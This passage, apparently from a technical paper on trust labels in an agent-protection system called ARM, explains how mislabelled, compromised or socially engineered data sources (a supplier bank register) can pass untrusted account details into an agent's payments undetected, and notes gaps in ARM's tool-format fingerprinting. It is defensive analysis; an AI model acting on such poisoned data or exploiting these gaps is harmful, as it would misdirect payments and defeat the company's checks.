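Suppose suppliers can edit their own bank details in a company's register through a website, but the company still labels the register 2. If anyone can open a supplier account, the correct level is 0. A payment based on the user's instruction, at level 3, and the register then gets 3 ⊓ 2 = 2 instead of 0. If the payment also depended on a stranger's email, its level would be 0 despite the mistake. A label that is too high matters most when all the other sources are trustworthy, because nothing else lowers the result. Labelling a source too low blocks legitimate work but does not let untrusted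 data through.

A correct label can also become wrong. If someone breaks into the register's server, lookups may return a fraudster's account number at level 2. ARM records a fingerprint of each tool's input format when the agent first uses the tool, and refuses later calls if the format changes. This doesn't catch a tool that keeps its input format but returns false data. Denning acknowledged in 1976 that a hardware fault can similarly make a certified program insecure. She suggested checking all flows again at run time, but a check that used the register's old label would make the same mistake.

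A trusted source can also be deceived. A fraudster might phone a clerk and persuade them to enter a new account number. The clerk has the authority to make the change, and the register stores it correctly. The account number therefore has level 2, because no label recorded the caller's influence on the clerk. The company could catch the fraud by calling the supplier on a phone number it already had, but recalculating the labels would give level 2 again.
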